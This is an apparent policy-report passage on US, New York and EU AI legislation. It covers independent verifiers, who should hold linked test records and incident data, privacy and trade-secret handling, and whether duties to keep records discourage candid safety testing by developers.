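The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised, shows how a law could encourage record-keeping. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verifier and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. The summary includes audits and incident reports but no duty to compare test results with incidents.

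The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would take away a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. A verifier would therefore want to keep a careful record of its advice. It would also be tempted to list every conceivable weakness, because this penalty does not apply to false alarms. Linked records would expose that habit by showing how many of its warnings proved correct.

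Parts of other federal proposals would also be useful. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to make testing before release mandatory. Their bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would have the Department of Energy run tests to collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents for each system. The department could later score these likelihoods as forecasts if someone also counted the incidents and the amount of use. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) proposes a standard template for documenting models, including their release dates and evaluation results, which would make records from different companies easier to compare.

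The Senate's discussions were at an earlier stage in the autumn. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles from the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A record of forecasts that matched later outcomes would be good evidence for a developer to offer.

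### Who should hold the linked data

Even if the law required both test records and outcome data, someone would still have to link them. The developer, the regulator or an independent trustee could do this, and each has different advantages.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the test results and usage logs, so no conversations leave the company | Can choose what to keep or release, and gains from a good result |
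| Regulator | Can compel companies to supply data and can compare them | Companies may fear that it will use the data to penalise them |
| Independent trustee | Has no stake in the result and can hold forecasts and outcomes apart until it is time to compare them | Needs long-term funding, and cannot compel anyone without a legal mandate |

Several holders can share the work. The developer could keep the conversations and send the trustee only the counts for each dated model version. Evaluators could deposit their test records and forecasts with the trustee on the day of the decision. The trustee would match the records, and the regulator would receive the results and order companies to supply anything missing.

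The council with the tenants' chatbot could arrange this through its contract, whether or not any AI law covers its supplier. After three months, the two housing officers might report to the trustee that they had found 38 serious errors in 2,000 sampled replies from the 1 March version. The error rate would be 1.9%, close to the council's forecast of 2%, and the trustee would not have seen any tenants' messages.

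The verifiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would be poor trustees, despite their access to developers' records. A verifier's licence depends on how the models it has approved turn out, so it should not control the data that could prove its approval wrong. Developers also hire the verifiers, although the bill would require safeguards for their independence.

Outcome records raise more privacy concerns than test records. Evaluators invent most test prompts, so keeping them for ten years usually poses no privacy risk. Usage logs contain real conversations, and even counts can identify people. If only one tenant in a small town faced eviction in a given week, a report of one failed reply about evictions would reveal whom it concerned. The trustee can reduce this risk by combining weeks or topics until the groups are large enough.

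Deployment simulation uses real people's conversations as test questions, so it does not fit this division. A developer could keep each score and the model version under a random identifier and delete the conversation when users' choices or privacy law require it. Nobody could then regrade the replies by a different rule, so the developer should check its graders against human judgement before deleting the conversation.

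Trade secrets are easier to handle. New York lets developers redact them from published documents, as long as the developers describe what they removed and why, to the extent that secrecy allows. In a linked archive, the most sensitive commercial fact may be how many people use each version. The trustee needs that number to calculate a rate, but it can publish only the rate and its margin of error. If the margin would reveal the number, the trustee can round the figures.

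### Whether recording duties discourage candid testing

A duty to keep test records could also discourage honest testing. Suppose a developer discovers a danger, records it, and releases the model with a filter that later fails. Injured people and state prosecutors may then use the record to show that the developer knew about the danger, while a competitor that never looked for it has no such record. Managers who see this risk may cancel exploratory tests, ask lawyers to supervise them, or have staff describe the results vaguely.

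Running fewer tests would produce less validation evidence. If companies also ran mainly the tests they expected to pass, range restriction would make even good tests look like poor predictors. OpenAI already treats evaluation results as legally sensitive, since its legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

New York's penalties may add to the problem by discouraging specific commitments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to register forecasts and archive every transcript than a promise to "assess risks appropriately."

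New York repealed its recording duty before anyone could see how developers would respond, so the objection rests on reasoning about incentives. But developers sometimes also have incentives to test and keep records. A developer that avoids testing may look negligent after an accident, especially if Congress adopts a duty to take reasonable precautions. New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and with good reason, and a dated test record may be the best proof of both.

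One reply to the objection is to protect companies that report openly. Under recital (j) of the European Commission's code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a recital in a voluntary code may carry little weight in a lawsuit. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, yet its office must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. This is close to the opposite of what candour requires, because the attorney general may see the reports but researchers cannot.

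A better rule would stop the regulator from using a deposited test record as grounds for a penalty, while leaving the company liable for any harm it causes and for lying about its tests. The protection should apply only to tests that the company deposits before release, so that a company would forfeit it by hiding an alarming result. Extending the protection to private lawsuits would encourage more candour, but lawmakers could reasonably refuse to do so because it could deprive injured people of their best evidence.

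Protecting employees and outside evaluators from retaliation would make test results harder to hide. California bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, but New York's amendments removed a similar section, as Cooley notes. The EU code forbids legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data.

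Another reply is to delay disclosure. The EU code limits how long a company can delay an outside evaluator's findings, normally to 30 business days. An archive of full test records could stay closed to the public for longer, for example until the developer retires the model, provided the trustee has the records from the start. This would protect test questions and spare companies some embarrassment while the product is on sale. It would protect companies less from liability, because a court may be able to order them to hand over sealed records. The delay must also end well before the retention period does. If both lasted five years from release, the company could be free to delete the records as soon as researchers were allowed to see them.

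Shared funding deals with a different disincentive: a developer that pays to validate a test bears the full cost and any embarrassment, while its competitors learn for free whether the test works. A legislature could fund an archive the way New York will fund the administration of the RAISE Act, by charging large developers proportionate shares of the cost. If the archive cost $6 million a year and six developers paid equal shares, each would pay $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the charge. The payments would have to be compulsory, because a trustee that relied on voluntary contributions might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed its largest donor.
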